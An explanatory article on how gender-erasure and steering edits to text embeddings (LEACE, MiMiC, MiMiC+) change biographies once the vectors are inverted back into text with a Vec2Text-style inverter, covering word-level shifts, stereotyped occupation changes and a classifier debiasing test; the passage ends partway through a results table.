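# What gender erasure changes in text: turning edited representations back into words

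## What the study asked, and how a vector is turned back into text

A language model turns each text it processes into a long list of numbers. Researchers can edit that list to remove or flip a property of the text, such as the gender of the person it describes. In *What Changed?*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) edited the lists for short web biographies in this way, then converted the edited lists back into words. The pronouns changed as intended, but job titles, credentials and topics also changed.

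The study exists because nobody can read the edited numbers directly. A researcher can check whether a classifier still predicts gender from them and measure how far they moved, but neither check shows what happened to the rest of the meaning. An edit aimed at gender could leave a surgeon's biography otherwise intact, or it could turn the surgeon into a nurse. People use these edits to control models and to find out how they work, and they tend to assume that an edit changes little besides the intended property. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) says that if a researcher edits a model to change a noun's grammatical number, the old and new sentences should differ only in that respect. According to the paper, this is hard to check because researchers lack pairs of sentences that differ in exactly that way.

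Avitan and his co-authors first posted their work on the preprint server arXiv in February 2024. They later renamed it, and the February 2025 version is titled *Intervention Lens*. The final version appeared in April 2025 as *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### Representations and edits

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector or representation. The encoder in this study, GTR-base, produces 768 numbers whether the text is a phrase or a paragraph. Developers train encoders to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, which makes the vectors useful for search. The vector for a query about heart surgery is close to the vectors for documents about heart surgery, even where the wording differs.

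Information such as "female" or "lawyer" is spread over many of the numbers in the list, not stored in any single one. Across thousands of biographies, the average vector for women differs slightly from the average vector for men, and a simple classifier can use this difference to predict gender.

In concept erasure, a researcher takes many representations with known labels, works out how the two groups differ, and alters the representations so that a classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Steering moves the representations of one group until they resemble those of the other, so the representation of a man's biography ends up roughly where a woman's would be. The study used one erasure method, LEACE, and two steering methods, MiMiC and MiMiC+. All three learn what "gender" is from labelled examples alone, so the results depend a good deal on where the labels came from.

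### From text to numbers and back

If s is the original text and s′ the new one, the whole procedure fits on a line:

s′ = inverse(edit(encode(s)))

The encoder turns the biography into a representation, the edit alters that representation, and the inverter produces a text whose own representation should be as close as possible to the altered one. The result is a counterfactual text, the biography as it might have read if the person's gender had been different. Avitan and colleagues expect it to differ minimally from the original if the inverter works properly and the edit changes only gender.

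An example from the proceedings version shows why both conditions matter. The original describes a woman with an undergraduate degree from Emory University and a law degree from the University of Houston Law Center. The edited text describes a man, as intended, but his undergraduate degree is from the "Houston College of Law" and his law degree is from Emory. Changing the gender did not require swapping the schools or renaming one of them.

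The edit may have caused the schools to swap, or the inverter may have mixed them up. To find out which, Avitan and colleagues also ran the inverter on unedited representations. The resulting text, called the reconstruction, is the baseline. If the schools are in the right order in the reconstruction but in the wrong order in the counterfactual text, the swap looks like a side effect of the edit.

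### The biographies and their gender labels

The texts are English biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected for *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of gender bias in software that predicts people's occupations, a task relevant to online recruiting. They searched sixteen snapshots, from 2014 to 2018, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. This gave 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The first sentence of each biography supplied the occupation label, and the rest served as the text. The median biography is 72 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

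De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in their biography, without asking them. They reasoned that people usually write their own biographies in the third person and that English pronouns indicate gender. They describe the result as likely self-identified gender, and acknowledge that a binary label erases people who fit neither category.

If pronouns determine the label, every other gendered feature of a biography (the first name, the medical speciality, a mention of a husband) only correlates with the label. An editing method that learns from the labels therefore cannot distinguish the features that define gender from those that merely accompany it.

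De-Arteaga and colleagues found that text still contains clues to gender after first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" are deleted. They trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, and balanced the data so that each of 21 occupations had as many women as men, which prevented the classifiers from guessing gender from the job. Chance accuracy was therefore 50 percent. A classifier that used only which words were present reached 65.5 percent, and a neural network reached 68.2 percent, relying most on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". In the full dataset, occupation is also a clue. For example, women make up only 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test set.

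So we should expect an edit that succeeds in changing gender, as these labels define it, to change more than the pronouns. Whether that is a fault depends on which of two questions, distinguished by De-Arteaga and colleagues, we want to answer. The first is what a classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's pronouns, which we can answer by swapping a few words. The second is what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, which also requires changing everything that goes along with gender. Edits to a representation seem to fall somewhere in between. Avitan and colleagues consider this an advantage, because texts often convey gender subtly and an edit to the representation can change cues that nobody has listed. But that also makes it hard to say in advance which changes are legitimate.

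### How the inverter works

The inverter is an adaptation of Vec2Text, a method that Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether companies that store representations in place of documents are really keeping the documents private. Earlier attempts had recovered little more than an unordered set of likely words. Vec2Text recovers whole sentences, and it needs no access to the inside of the encoder, only the ability to run new texts through it. It works in a loop:

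1. A language model, trained on pairs of texts and representations, takes the target representation and produces a first guess at the text.
2. The encoder turns the guess into a representation of its own.
3. The program subtracts this from the target, which shows in what direction the guess is off.
4. A second language model, the corrector, takes the target, the guess's representation, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and produces a better text.
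5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the two representations nearly coincide or the allotted steps run out.

One of the published examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but described him only as "an artist", born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. Its similarity to the target was 0.85, on a scale where 1 means that the two representations point the same way. The second text had the right profession and year but the wrong day and town, and its similarity was already 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact. Such details apparently change the representation very little, so a new date or place name in a counterfactual text is weak evidence that the edit had anything to do with it.

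The re-encoding in step 2 accounts for much of the method's accuracy. In one comparison by Morris and colleagues, a corrector that received the representation of each new guess got 52.0 percent of texts exactly right after fifty rounds, compared with 4.2 percent for a corrector without that feedback. A wider search also helps. In beam search, the program carries several candidate texts from step to step and keeps those whose representations are closest to the target.

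### How often it recovers the text

Vec2Text became known for recovering 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, later reran the original experiments with the models Morris's group had released. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained new inverters, some for newer commercial encoders, and tested them on short instructions with a much smaller search. They caution that their study is not a matched replication.

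| Test | Encoder | Text length | Search | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 20 steps, no beam search | 40.2% |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 steps, beam search | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 50 steps, beam search | 8.0% |
| Seputis and colleagues | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50 steps, beam search | 94.0% |
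| Seputis and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 50 steps, beam search | 8.1% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | 60–80 characters | up to 5 steps, no beam search | 11.1% (general), 14.8% (health) |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | up to 5 steps, no beam search | 24.5% (general), 47.4% (health) |

The headline result holds, but only for short texts and with a thorough search. Exact recovery is also a strict standard, since one missing comma counts as a failure. Only 8 percent of the 81-token texts came back exactly, but Morris and colleagues report a word-overlap score of 84 out of 100 for them, so most of the words were correct.

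Seputis and colleagues found that the released inverters do best on texts of the length they were trained for. An inverter built for 128-token texts recovered only 4.8 percent of 32-token texts exactly, compared with the 60.9 percent reported in the original paper. They suspect the higher figure came from a separate 32-token model that Morris's group never released.

All of these rates come from representations of real texts, so the inverter's output could be compared with the original. An edited representation has no original text, so nobody can score its output in the same way. Altered representations may also be harder to invert. When Morris and colleagues added a small amount of random noise, too little to harm search much, the word-overlap score fell to 13 percent of its usual level. A gender edit is far from random, though, and may well be easier to invert.

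### The study's own set-up

Avitan and colleagues kept GTR-base as the encoder. It computes a vector for each word, and they averaged the vectors from its last layer into one representation per biography. The 92 percent figure was for 32-token texts, but the median biography has 72 tokens, so they trained their own inverter for 64-token texts.

The inverter was trained in two stages. According to the February 2025 version of the paper, it made 30 passes through Natural Questions, a collection of Wikipedia passages, and then 20 through the biographies. The first version gives these numbers as 50 and 10. The second stage makes the inverter better at the set phrases of professional biographies. But these are the same texts whose gender patterns the study is trying to observe, so the inverter may have learned from them which topics tend to go with "she".

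To produce the texts, Avitan and colleagues allowed 20 correction steps, keeping four candidates at a time (a beam of 4). Their account of the corrector is not quite consistent. In an appendix to the February 2025 version, they describe a corrector trained on the biographies for ten rounds, but in the main text they say they used the ready-made Natural Questions corrector from Morris's group. The difference could matter because the released Natural Questions models were built for 32-token texts. On 64-token biographies, that corrector would be working well outside the length at which Seputis and colleagues found it reliable.

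## Choosing how to edit gender in the vector

Avitan and colleagues used three edits, LEACE, MiMiC and MiMiC+. Each is affine, meaning that it multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and then adds a fixed vector. A formula gives the matrix from the averages and spread of the labelled representations, with no training loop.

### LEACE: making the averages equal

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, wanted to stop every linear classifier from predicting a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. A linear classifier scores a vector by multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding up the results, so a group's average score equals the score of its average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, they get the same average score whatever the weights are. Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can then do no better than making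 the same guess for every vector. They also prove the converse, so equal class averages are both necessary and sufficient for linear erasure.

Many edits make the averages equal. Replacing every vector with zeros would do it, at the cost of everything else in the text. Among all affine edits that meet the condition, LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared distance between the old vectors and the new:

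LEACE(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the representation and μ is the average over all biographies. W whitens the data, rescaling it so that the spread is the same in every direction. P projects the whitened data onto the direction along which it varies with gender, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the resulting component from x. With two classes, this moves every vector parallel to the line between the two class averages, by an amount that depends on its starting position.

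Keeping the edit small matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, then measured how badly the model predicted text. Its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that can give the same guarantee but ignores correlations between features. Using only SAL would have led them to overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

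They also tested LEACE on the biographies, using representations from an older model, BERT. Classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, and accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. So, at least as measured by a classifier, a linear edit can remove gender and keep most of the information about profession.

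### MiMiC and MiMiC+: moving one group onto the other

Erasure is unsuitable for some tasks. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of toxic language, where a model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text might produce more toxic text. The paper therefore derives edits that steer one class, the source, towards the other, the target. If only the class averages have to match, the smallest such edit adds the difference between them to every source vector.

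MiMiC, short for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals, also matches the covariance, which describes how widely each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Write m for a class average and S for a class covariance matrix:

MiMiC(x) = m_target + A(x − m_source)

A = S_source^(−1/2) (S_source^(1/2) S_target S_source^(1/2))^(1/2) S_source^(−1/2)

For a vector with a single number, A is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's, so MiMiC keeps a person's position relative to their group. A woman whose number is two standard deviations above the women's average would move to two standard deviations above the men's average. Singh and colleagues show that MiMiC makes the smallest squared change that matches both the averages and the covariances. If the vectors in each class follow a normal distribution, this is also the smallest squared change that turns one whole distribution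 into the other.

MiMiC+ adds a further push in the same direction:

MiMiC+(x) = MiMiC(x) + α(m_target − m_source), with α = 2

The formula in the February 2025 version of the study reverses the two averages, which would push vectors back towards the source class. The first version's formula pushes them towards the target class, as the one here does. With α = 2, the average edited vector for women ends up past the average for men, by twice the original distance between the two groups' averages.

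### A woman engineer, edited three ways

Suppose a representation had only two numbers. The first measures how feminine the pronouns are, and the second measures how much of the vocabulary comes from care work. Women average (1, 0.5) and men average (−1, −0.5). The groups are the same size, and within each group the two numbers are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

A woman engineer at (1, −0.5) has the pronouns of the average woman and uses as little care-work vocabulary as the average man.

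**LEACE.** The overall average is (0, 0). Because the two groups have the same round shape, the whitening cancels out, and the formula removes whatever part of her vector lies along (1, 0.5):

(1 × 1 + (−0.5) × 0.5) / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6

(1, −0.5) − 0.6 × (1, 0.5) = (0.4, −0.8)

**MiMiC.** The covariances already match, so A changes nothing and only the shift from the women's average to the men's remains, which is (−2, −1):

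(1, −0.5) + (−2, −1) = (−1, −1.5)

**MiMiC+.** Two more shifts of the same size follow:

(−1, −1.5) + 2 × (−2, −1) = (−5, −3.5)

Changing only her pronouns would move her to (−1, −0.5). None of the three edits puts her there, and all of them lower her care-work score, which was already low. Under MiMiC, a woman with one unit less care-work vocabulary than the average woman becomes a man with one unit less than the average man. MiMiC+ puts her five standard deviations from the average man, where there may be no real biographies.

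LEACE can create a difference in content between two texts that differed only in gender. A male engineer who differs from the female engineer only in his pronouns starts at (−1, −0.5), and LEACE moves him to (0, 0). The two engineers had the same care-work score before the edit, but their scores differ by 0.8 after it.

Yet every edit did what its definition requires. Changing the pronouns alone would have moved the vectors less than MiMiC did (2 units against about 2.2), but it would not have met MiMiC's condition. The edited women would average (−1, 0.5) and the men (−1, −0.5), so a classifier could still tell them apart by their care-work vocabulary. Because that vocabulary correlates with gender, an edit must move it too to meet the condition.

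"Smallest change" also refers to distance between vectors, which is a poor guide to meaning. The example of Nabo Gass suggests that an edit that is tiny by this measure could still give someone the wrong home town.

The correlation in this example is invented. How far real biographies move depends on how closely gender and occupation align in the 768-number vectors. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this by erasing one concept with LEACE and checking what share of another concept's predictability disappears. They also trained a transformation to separate such concepts before erasing one of them. Adding it to existing erasure methods raised accuracy for the worst-served group by an average of 21.89 points, while leaving about as much of the erased concept as those methods leave alone. Some of the damage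 therefore seems to come from how the encoder arranges the concepts, and to be avoidable.

### Traces that a linear edit misses

Two groups of vectors can have the same average and still be distinguishable. If the women's vectors lay in a ring and the men's in a cluster at its centre, no linear classifier could separate them, but a classifier that measured distance from the centre could. MiMiC would shrink or stretch the ring until its spread matched the cluster's, but the ring would still be hollow, so the same kind of classifier could still do better than chance. The inverter is a neural network and can use nonlinear patterns, so it might recover "she" from a biography's vector even when no linear classifier can detect gender in it.

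Belrose and colleagues suspected that no edit could block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. Later work has made some progress against nonlinear classifiers. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) train a nonlinear classifier to predict the property, then move each vector a small step in the direction that would most weaken the prediction. They allow only directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary, and cap the length of each step. Every eight rounds they train a new classifier, since removing the most obvious signal can expose another.

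The restriction is meant to protect other concepts without requiring researchers to list them, which helps because they rarely know everything a vector encodes. Across 119 settings in text and images, adding these steps to earlier erasure methods removed more of the target concept with little harm to the other concepts measured. An inverter trained only on real vectors should also work well on edited vectors that stay close to real ones, though this is a guess. But a realistic vector may no longer describe the same person. For example, an edit could turn a male surgeon's biography into a female nurse's, since both are realistic.

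### Protecting the occupation

If we know what information we want to keep, we can require the edit to preserve it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) does this with SPLINCE, which makes gender linearly unpredictable from the vectors while leaving their covariance with a chosen label, such as occupation, unchanged.

That protects the label across the whole dataset, but not necessarily for each person. Suppose, in the two-number example, that the occupation label varies only with the care-work score. SPLINCE must then remove (1, 0.5) and leave (0, 1) unchanged. The woman engineer's vector is the sum of (1, 0.5) and (0, −1), so it becomes (0, −1). Her care-work score falls by 0.5, compared with 0.3 under LEACE. The male engineer's vector again becomes (0, 0), so the two are now one unit apart.

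*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that something like this is unavoidable. If 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men work in care, and a linear score gives every care worker 1 and everyone else 0, women average 0.8 and men 0.2. LEACE and SPLINCE both require the two averages to be equal. To meet that requirement and keep the 1-point gap between jobs for both genders, women must score 0.6 lower than men in the same job. He and colleagues prove more generally that when the label (here, occupation) and the attribute (here, gender) are associated, an edit cannot equalise the genders both overall and within each occupation unless it gives up the linear signal for occupation. They call the gender information that remains within each occupation conditional leakage.

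SPLINCE necessarily allows conditional leakage because Holstege and colleagues designed it to keep the occupation signal. Perfect nonlinear erasure doesn't avoid the leakage either, because He and colleagues prove a matching result for it. The theorem may also explain why the gap between women and men went back up from 0.084 to 0.158 in the BERT test when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors. Accuracy recovered slightly after the refit, to 78.1 percent.

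He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages within each task group but leaves the remaining overall difference. Applied to biographies, it would give male and female nurses the same average vector but leave women as a whole closer to nursing. That seems nearer to what most people mean by changing only the gender.

So far the evidence comes from images. In 19,237 chest X-rays, 88 percent of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without one. He and colleagues tried to hide the tube and keep the diagnosis. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker who saw only the vectors did worse at detecting tubes than someone who guessed from the diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, with a similar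 amount of conditional leakage. Fitting it requires data with both labels, and He and colleagues worked it out for a yes-or-no task, whereas the biographies cover 28 occupations.

### Newer ways to swap a concept

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) returns to steering, with a method that turns one concept into another. It makes the edited vectors covary with the source label as the original vectors did with the target label, using the affine edit that changes the vectors least. The paper compares this method with LEACE-Switch, which doubles LEACE's correction and so turns each of two concepts into the other.

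When used to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator, LEACE-Switch also worsened the images produced by requests for motorcycles, whose match to the word fell from 70.7 to 53.3. With MidSteer, the match stayed at 70.7. In the language model Llama 2, MidSteer at its highest reported strength lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left the score for four unrelated concepts almost unchanged, at 8.48 compared with 8.46. Ordinary steering at the same strength cut the score for the unrelated concepts to 3.11.

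For gender in the biographies, though, MidSteer has no such advantage. Everyone in the dataset has one of two labels, so covariance with "man" is the negative of covariance with "woman", and MidSteer's formula becomes the same as LEACE-Switch's. The woman engineer's vector would move to (−0.2, −1.1), again with less care-work vocabulary than the original. The tests on unrelated concepts are not very reassuring either, because occupation is related to gender.

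*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) is designed to preserve everything except the erased concept. It repeatedly rotates the vectors and reshapes each coordinate, separately for women and men, until both groups fill the same bell-shaped cloud. Each group's map is reversible, so in principle nothing else is lost. To produce a counterfactual, a program applies the women's map to a woman's vector, then the men's map in reverse. Reversibility still allows infinitely many ways to pair women's vectors with men's. Saillenfest favours pairings close to a straight shift between the group averages, the direction that caused trouble for the engineer.

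Saillenfest tested the method on 628 biographies of under 32 tokens, using GTR vectors and the inversion method of Morris and colleagues. The reference texts were the original biographies with the gendered words swapped by rule. BLEU measures overlap in wording with the reference, out of 100, and BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, with a maximum of 1. "Linear OT" is another name for the MiMiC map. For the first row, Saillenfest encoded the reference texts and inverted the vectors without editing them.

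| Vector given to the inverter | Gender words matching the target | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text, encoded | 98% | 78.7 | 0.98 |
| Shift between averages | 46% | 61.0 | 0.97 |
| Linear OT (MiMiC) | 65% | 60.5 | 0.97 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 | 0.93 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 | 0.93 |

MUtE changes gender more reliably than MiMiC but keeps far less of the wording. Saillenfest argues that the simpler edits score well on overlap largely because they change too little, and the low share of correct gender words supports that. But the first row shows that some vectors change the gender and little else, and that the inverter can turn them back into text. None of the edits produces these vectors.

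One biography describes a male mathematician with a first degree from Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and a doctorate from the University of South Carolina. The Linear OT version keeps both institutions but mixes pronouns ("He received her BA") and ends with a stray "Tri Carolina". The MUtE version uses "she" and "her" throughout but places Mercyhurst in South Carolina and the doctorate at an "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

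## What changed in the rewritten biographies

To test whether the edits changed the gender that readers perceive, Avitan and colleagues hired five native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether the person in each text was male, female or unclear. Each row below covers 100 texts and gives the counts before and after the edit.

| Edit | Biographies of | Read as male | Read as female | Unclear |
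|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | women | 11 → 66 | 85 → 26 | 4 → 8 |
| LEACE | men | 92 → 64 | 5 → 32 | 3 → 4 |
| MiMiC | women | 3 → 82 | 97 → 17 | 0 → 1 |
| MiMiC | men | 90 → 9 | 10 → 86 | 0 → 5 |
| MiMiC+ | women | 12 → 84 | 87 → 16 | 1 → 0 |
| MiMiC+ | men | 91 → 9 | 9 → 88 | 0 → 3 |

Annotators read 82 percent of the women's biographies as male after MiMiC edited them, and 86 percent of the men's as female. There was little room for improvement, since the annotators' readings matched the dataset's labels for only 85 to 97 percent of the unedited texts. In an earlier version of the paper, *Natural Language Counterfactuals through Representation Surgery* (2024), Avitan and colleagues reported a success rate of over 96 percent for both steering methods, which these counts do not support.

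MiMiC+ did two points better than MiMiC in each direction, which is well within the noise for samples of 100. The extra push therefore seems to have had little or no effect on perceived gender, though it clearly affected the rest of the text.

### Erased, but not neutral

LEACE, by contrast, is meant to leave a reader of the edited text unable to tell which gender the original had. Before the edit, annotators read 11 percent of the women's biographies and 92 percent of the men's as male. Afterwards the figures were 66 and 64 percent, so the original gender made almost no difference to how they read the text. There is little sign here that the inverter picked up nonlinear traces of gender, which a linear edit can leave behind. With 100 texts per group, though, a remaining difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

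Yet few of the texts became neutral, as annotators marked only 12 of the 200 edited texts as unclear, compared with 7 before the edit. An English biography in the third person needs pronouns, so the inverter has to write some even when the vector doesn't indicate which to use. Occasionally it wrote "he/she", but more often it mixed masculine and feminine words, as in a LEACE text that begins "She focuses her practice" and then calls the same person "Mr. Robinson".

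The inverter also produced more male texts than expected. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), 53.7 percent of the biographies in the dataset are of men. At that rate, about 107 of the 200 texts would have been male, but annotators counted 130, more than chance would explain. The excess might come from the inverter's earlier training on Wikipedia passages, or from annotators choosing "male" when the cues conflict. Either way, someone who uses LEACE to make generated text gender-neutral may get text that is mostly about men.

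### How the study measured changes in wording

To find out what else had changed, Avitan and colleagues compared how often each word occurs in the counterfactual texts and in the reconstructions:

score(w) = log [ p(w | edited) / p(w | unedited) ]

Here p(w | edited) is the word's share of all words in the counterfactual texts, and p(w | unedited) is its share in the reconstructions. If "nurses" rose from 30 to 90 occurrences per 100,000 words, the ratio would be 3 and the score about 1.1, while a fall from 90 to 30 would score about −1.1.

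The score comes from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if unrelated. With the edited and unedited sets weighted equally, a word's PMI with either set is log [ 2p(w, set) / p(w) ]. Subtracting one PMI from the other cancels the 2 and the word's overall frequency p(w), leaving the log ratio above.

Changes that the inverter makes even without an edit affect both sets and should cancel out. Avitan and colleagues ran the comparison on 7,578 biographies of men and 6,982 of women, all 64 tokens or fewer. For each edit and direction, they published the 30 words that rose most and the 30 that fell most.

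The measure favours rare words, which may be why neither "he" nor "she" appears in any of the lists for LEACE or MiMiC, although swapping them is MiMiC's most visible effect. If "she" occurred in a tenth of the men's reconstructions and in most of the counterfactuals, its frequency would rise eight- or ninefold. Avitan and colleagues add 0.000001 in the calculation, which prevents division by zero. If the 7,578 texts had 45 words each, a word that occurred five times in the counterfactuals and never in the reconstructions would therefore get a ratio of about 16 and rank above "she". They drop words with a frequency below five, but five occurrences is still weak evidence. They also do not publish the scores or counts, so we cannot tell which words in the lists changed often enough to matter.

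### Which words rose and fell

The table gives a selection from the lists, including words that suit no obvious theme.

| Edit | More frequent | Less frequent |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE, women's biographies | him, he's, mr, authority, adventure, hunger, luxury | classrooms, volunteering, compassion, babies, experimental, accredited |
| LEACE, men's biographies | ms, she's, colleagues, leaders, grace, teach, mri | elite, theater, hollywood, mentor, pastoral, patience |
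| MiMiC, women to men | mr, him, robert, developer, managers, veterinary, esl | she's, mrs, girl, caring, classrooms, refugee, plants |
| MiMiC, men to women | ms, she's, marie, newborn, maternal, domestic, exploring | himself, prof, edward, enterprise, hardware, theater, patience |
| MiMiC+, women to men | he's, mr, guy, developer, chairman, nephrology, juicy | she, her, mother, pregnancy, elementary, assisting, january |
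| MiMiC+, men to women | ms, women's, nurses, parenting, maternity, empowerment, crisis | he, his, michael, engineer, developer, funded, subject |

Titles, pronouns and first names changed as intended. Avitan and colleagues also describe a shift in the other words, with care, education and emotion on the feminine side and authority, technology and professional life on the masculine side. Some words fit this pattern well. When MiMiC rewrites men's biographies as women's, "enterprise", "hardware" and "trustee" become rarer, and "newborn", "maternal" and "geriatric" become more common.

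Other words fit a gender stereotype only if the reader already knows which way the edit went. After LEACE, "authority" rose in women's biographies and "leaders" rose in men's. Avitan and colleagues treat "authority" as a move towards masculine themes and "leaders" as a move towards feminine ones, because they associate leadership with teamwork. They count "esl" among the professional and technical terms that rise when women's biographies are edited to be about men, but it usually stands for English as a second language, a school subject. "Patience" fell in men's biographies under both LEACE and MiMiC, although the stereotype predicts a rise. "Greater" rose in both directions under LEACE, so it can hardly mark either gender.

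Several entries may not be ordinary words. The lists are in lower case, so "grace", which Avitan and colleagues group with positive emotions and personal growth, could be a woman's name. "Joy" could be a name too, and in one list it comes right after "elizabeth". "Kau" and "murya" look like fragments, and "et" may come from "et al." in citations. Some entries are ten-digit strings, such as 1215242727, that resemble the registration numbers American health workers quote in their biographies. The inverter often gets those numbers wrong.

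Comparing the two directions gives a rough check on which associations are real. A word tied to one gender should rise when biographies are changed to that gender and fall when they are changed to the other. Ten words in the MiMiC lists pass this test. Nine are overt gender words or first names (for example "himself", "mrs" and "nicole"), and the tenth is "mn", probably Minnesota. In the MiMiC+ lists, 19 words pass, and apart from "joy" the only one that isn't an overt gender word or a first name is "developer". No word passes in the LEACE lists, but the test is weak there because LEACE moves each group only part of the way, and even the pronouns fail.

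A top-30 word list is short, but related words can together show a pattern that no single word does. MiMiC+ adds "maternity", "birth" and "mothers" to men's biographies and removes "mother", "pregnancy" and "daughter" from women's. The link with motherhood therefore looks well supported, and so does the one with software development. The evidence for the broader themes of leadership, adventure and personal growth is much weaker.

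### Individual biographies

Avitan and colleagues also published twelve pairs of texts, which they describe as a random sample. Each pair consists of a reconstruction and a counterfactual text made from the same biography. Five of them show how much the outcome varies:

| Edit | Reconstruction | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| MiMiC+, man to woman | "He practices in Fayetteville, Arkansas" with the credentials of an MD | "She practices in Fayetteville, Arkansas" with the credentials of an RN |
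| MiMiC+, man to woman | "Dr. Russ Meka", with a Ph.D. from Michigan and a research fellowship in Norway | "Ms. Meka", with a Ph.D. from Rutgers, where she is an assistant professor |
| MiMiC, man to woman | Dr. Ahn, certified by the American Board of Pediatrics | Dr. Ahn, certified by the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics" |
| MiMiC, woman to man | Naomi, a registered nurse with a master's degree in nursing | Naomi, still "she" and still a nurse, with a master's degree in cardiology |
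| MiMiC+, woman to man | "Her work specializes in counseling clients" on information security | "His work specializes in information security counseling" |

The clearest side effect is the change from physician to registered nurse ("RN"). This change is an error if we want to know how the same biography would read with other pronouns. We would also expect it from an edit that matches group averages when occupation correlates with gender.

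Meka lost the title "Dr." but kept the doctorate that entitles her to it, and she gained a professorship. Avitan and colleagues report that "Dr." often becomes "Ms." when the edit turns a male doctor's biography into a woman's, but they give no count. Dr. Ahn kept her title and her residency, a stage of training for physicians, but gained a nurse's certification, so she now has the credentials of two professions.

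Naomi's biography went wrong in the opposite way. The pronouns stayed feminine, but her degree changed from nursing to a medical speciality. Someone who checked only the pronouns would conclude that the edit had done nothing.

The edits don't always change the work a biography describes. In the information-security consultant's biography, MiMiC+, the most forceful of the three edits, changed the pronoun and rearranged the sentence but left the work much the same. Perhaps consultants of both genders describe this work in similar terms, which would leave the edit little to exaggerate.

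MiMiC+ can also add details with no basis in the original. One biography says only that Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer, handles "a variety of different issues". LEACE kept his name and left his practice unspecified. MiMiC produced a "Ms. Wax" whose fields include employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. MiMiC+ produced a "Ms. Barry" who practises family law and whose specialities include child custody and "spousal care". Avitan and colleagues mark such additions as stereotypical or otherwise undesired.

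Side effects also appear without an inverter, in models that write text directly. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* reports that gender edits inside GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b also changed unrelated parts of their text. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) calls changes of profession the most notable of these side effects and attributes them to bias in both the models and the training data.

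### Training a classifier on the rewritten texts

A counterfactual text with side effects may still be useful. Avitan and colleagues added the texts to the training data of a classifier that predicts a person's profession, hoping it would rely less on gender. Each new text kept the original's profession label but had a different apparent gender.

They measured bias by the gap in true positive rate between women and men. For female surgeons, the true positive rate is the share whom the classifier correctly identifies as surgeons. In one test by De-Arteaga and colleagues, that rate was 54.5 percent for female surgeons and 71 percent for male surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points. If a recruiter had used that classifier to find surgeons, women would have made up 11.6 percent of the surgeons it found, compared with 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the data.

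Avitan and colleagues combined the gaps for all K professions into one number, the root mean square:

gap = √[ (gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap_K²) / K ]

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. If two professions have gaps of 2 and 20 points, the average gap is 11, but the root mean square is 14.2. Squaring also discards the sign, so a gap that favours women counts the same as one that favours men.

Avitan and colleagues used a linear classifier on top of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They trained it three times on each dataset and averaged the results. The F1 score combines the share of a profession's members that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that profession.

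| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42 | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Reconstructions only | 81.52 | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Originals without overt gender markers | 85.33 | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals plus LEACE texts | 86.59 | 81.80 | 12.95 |
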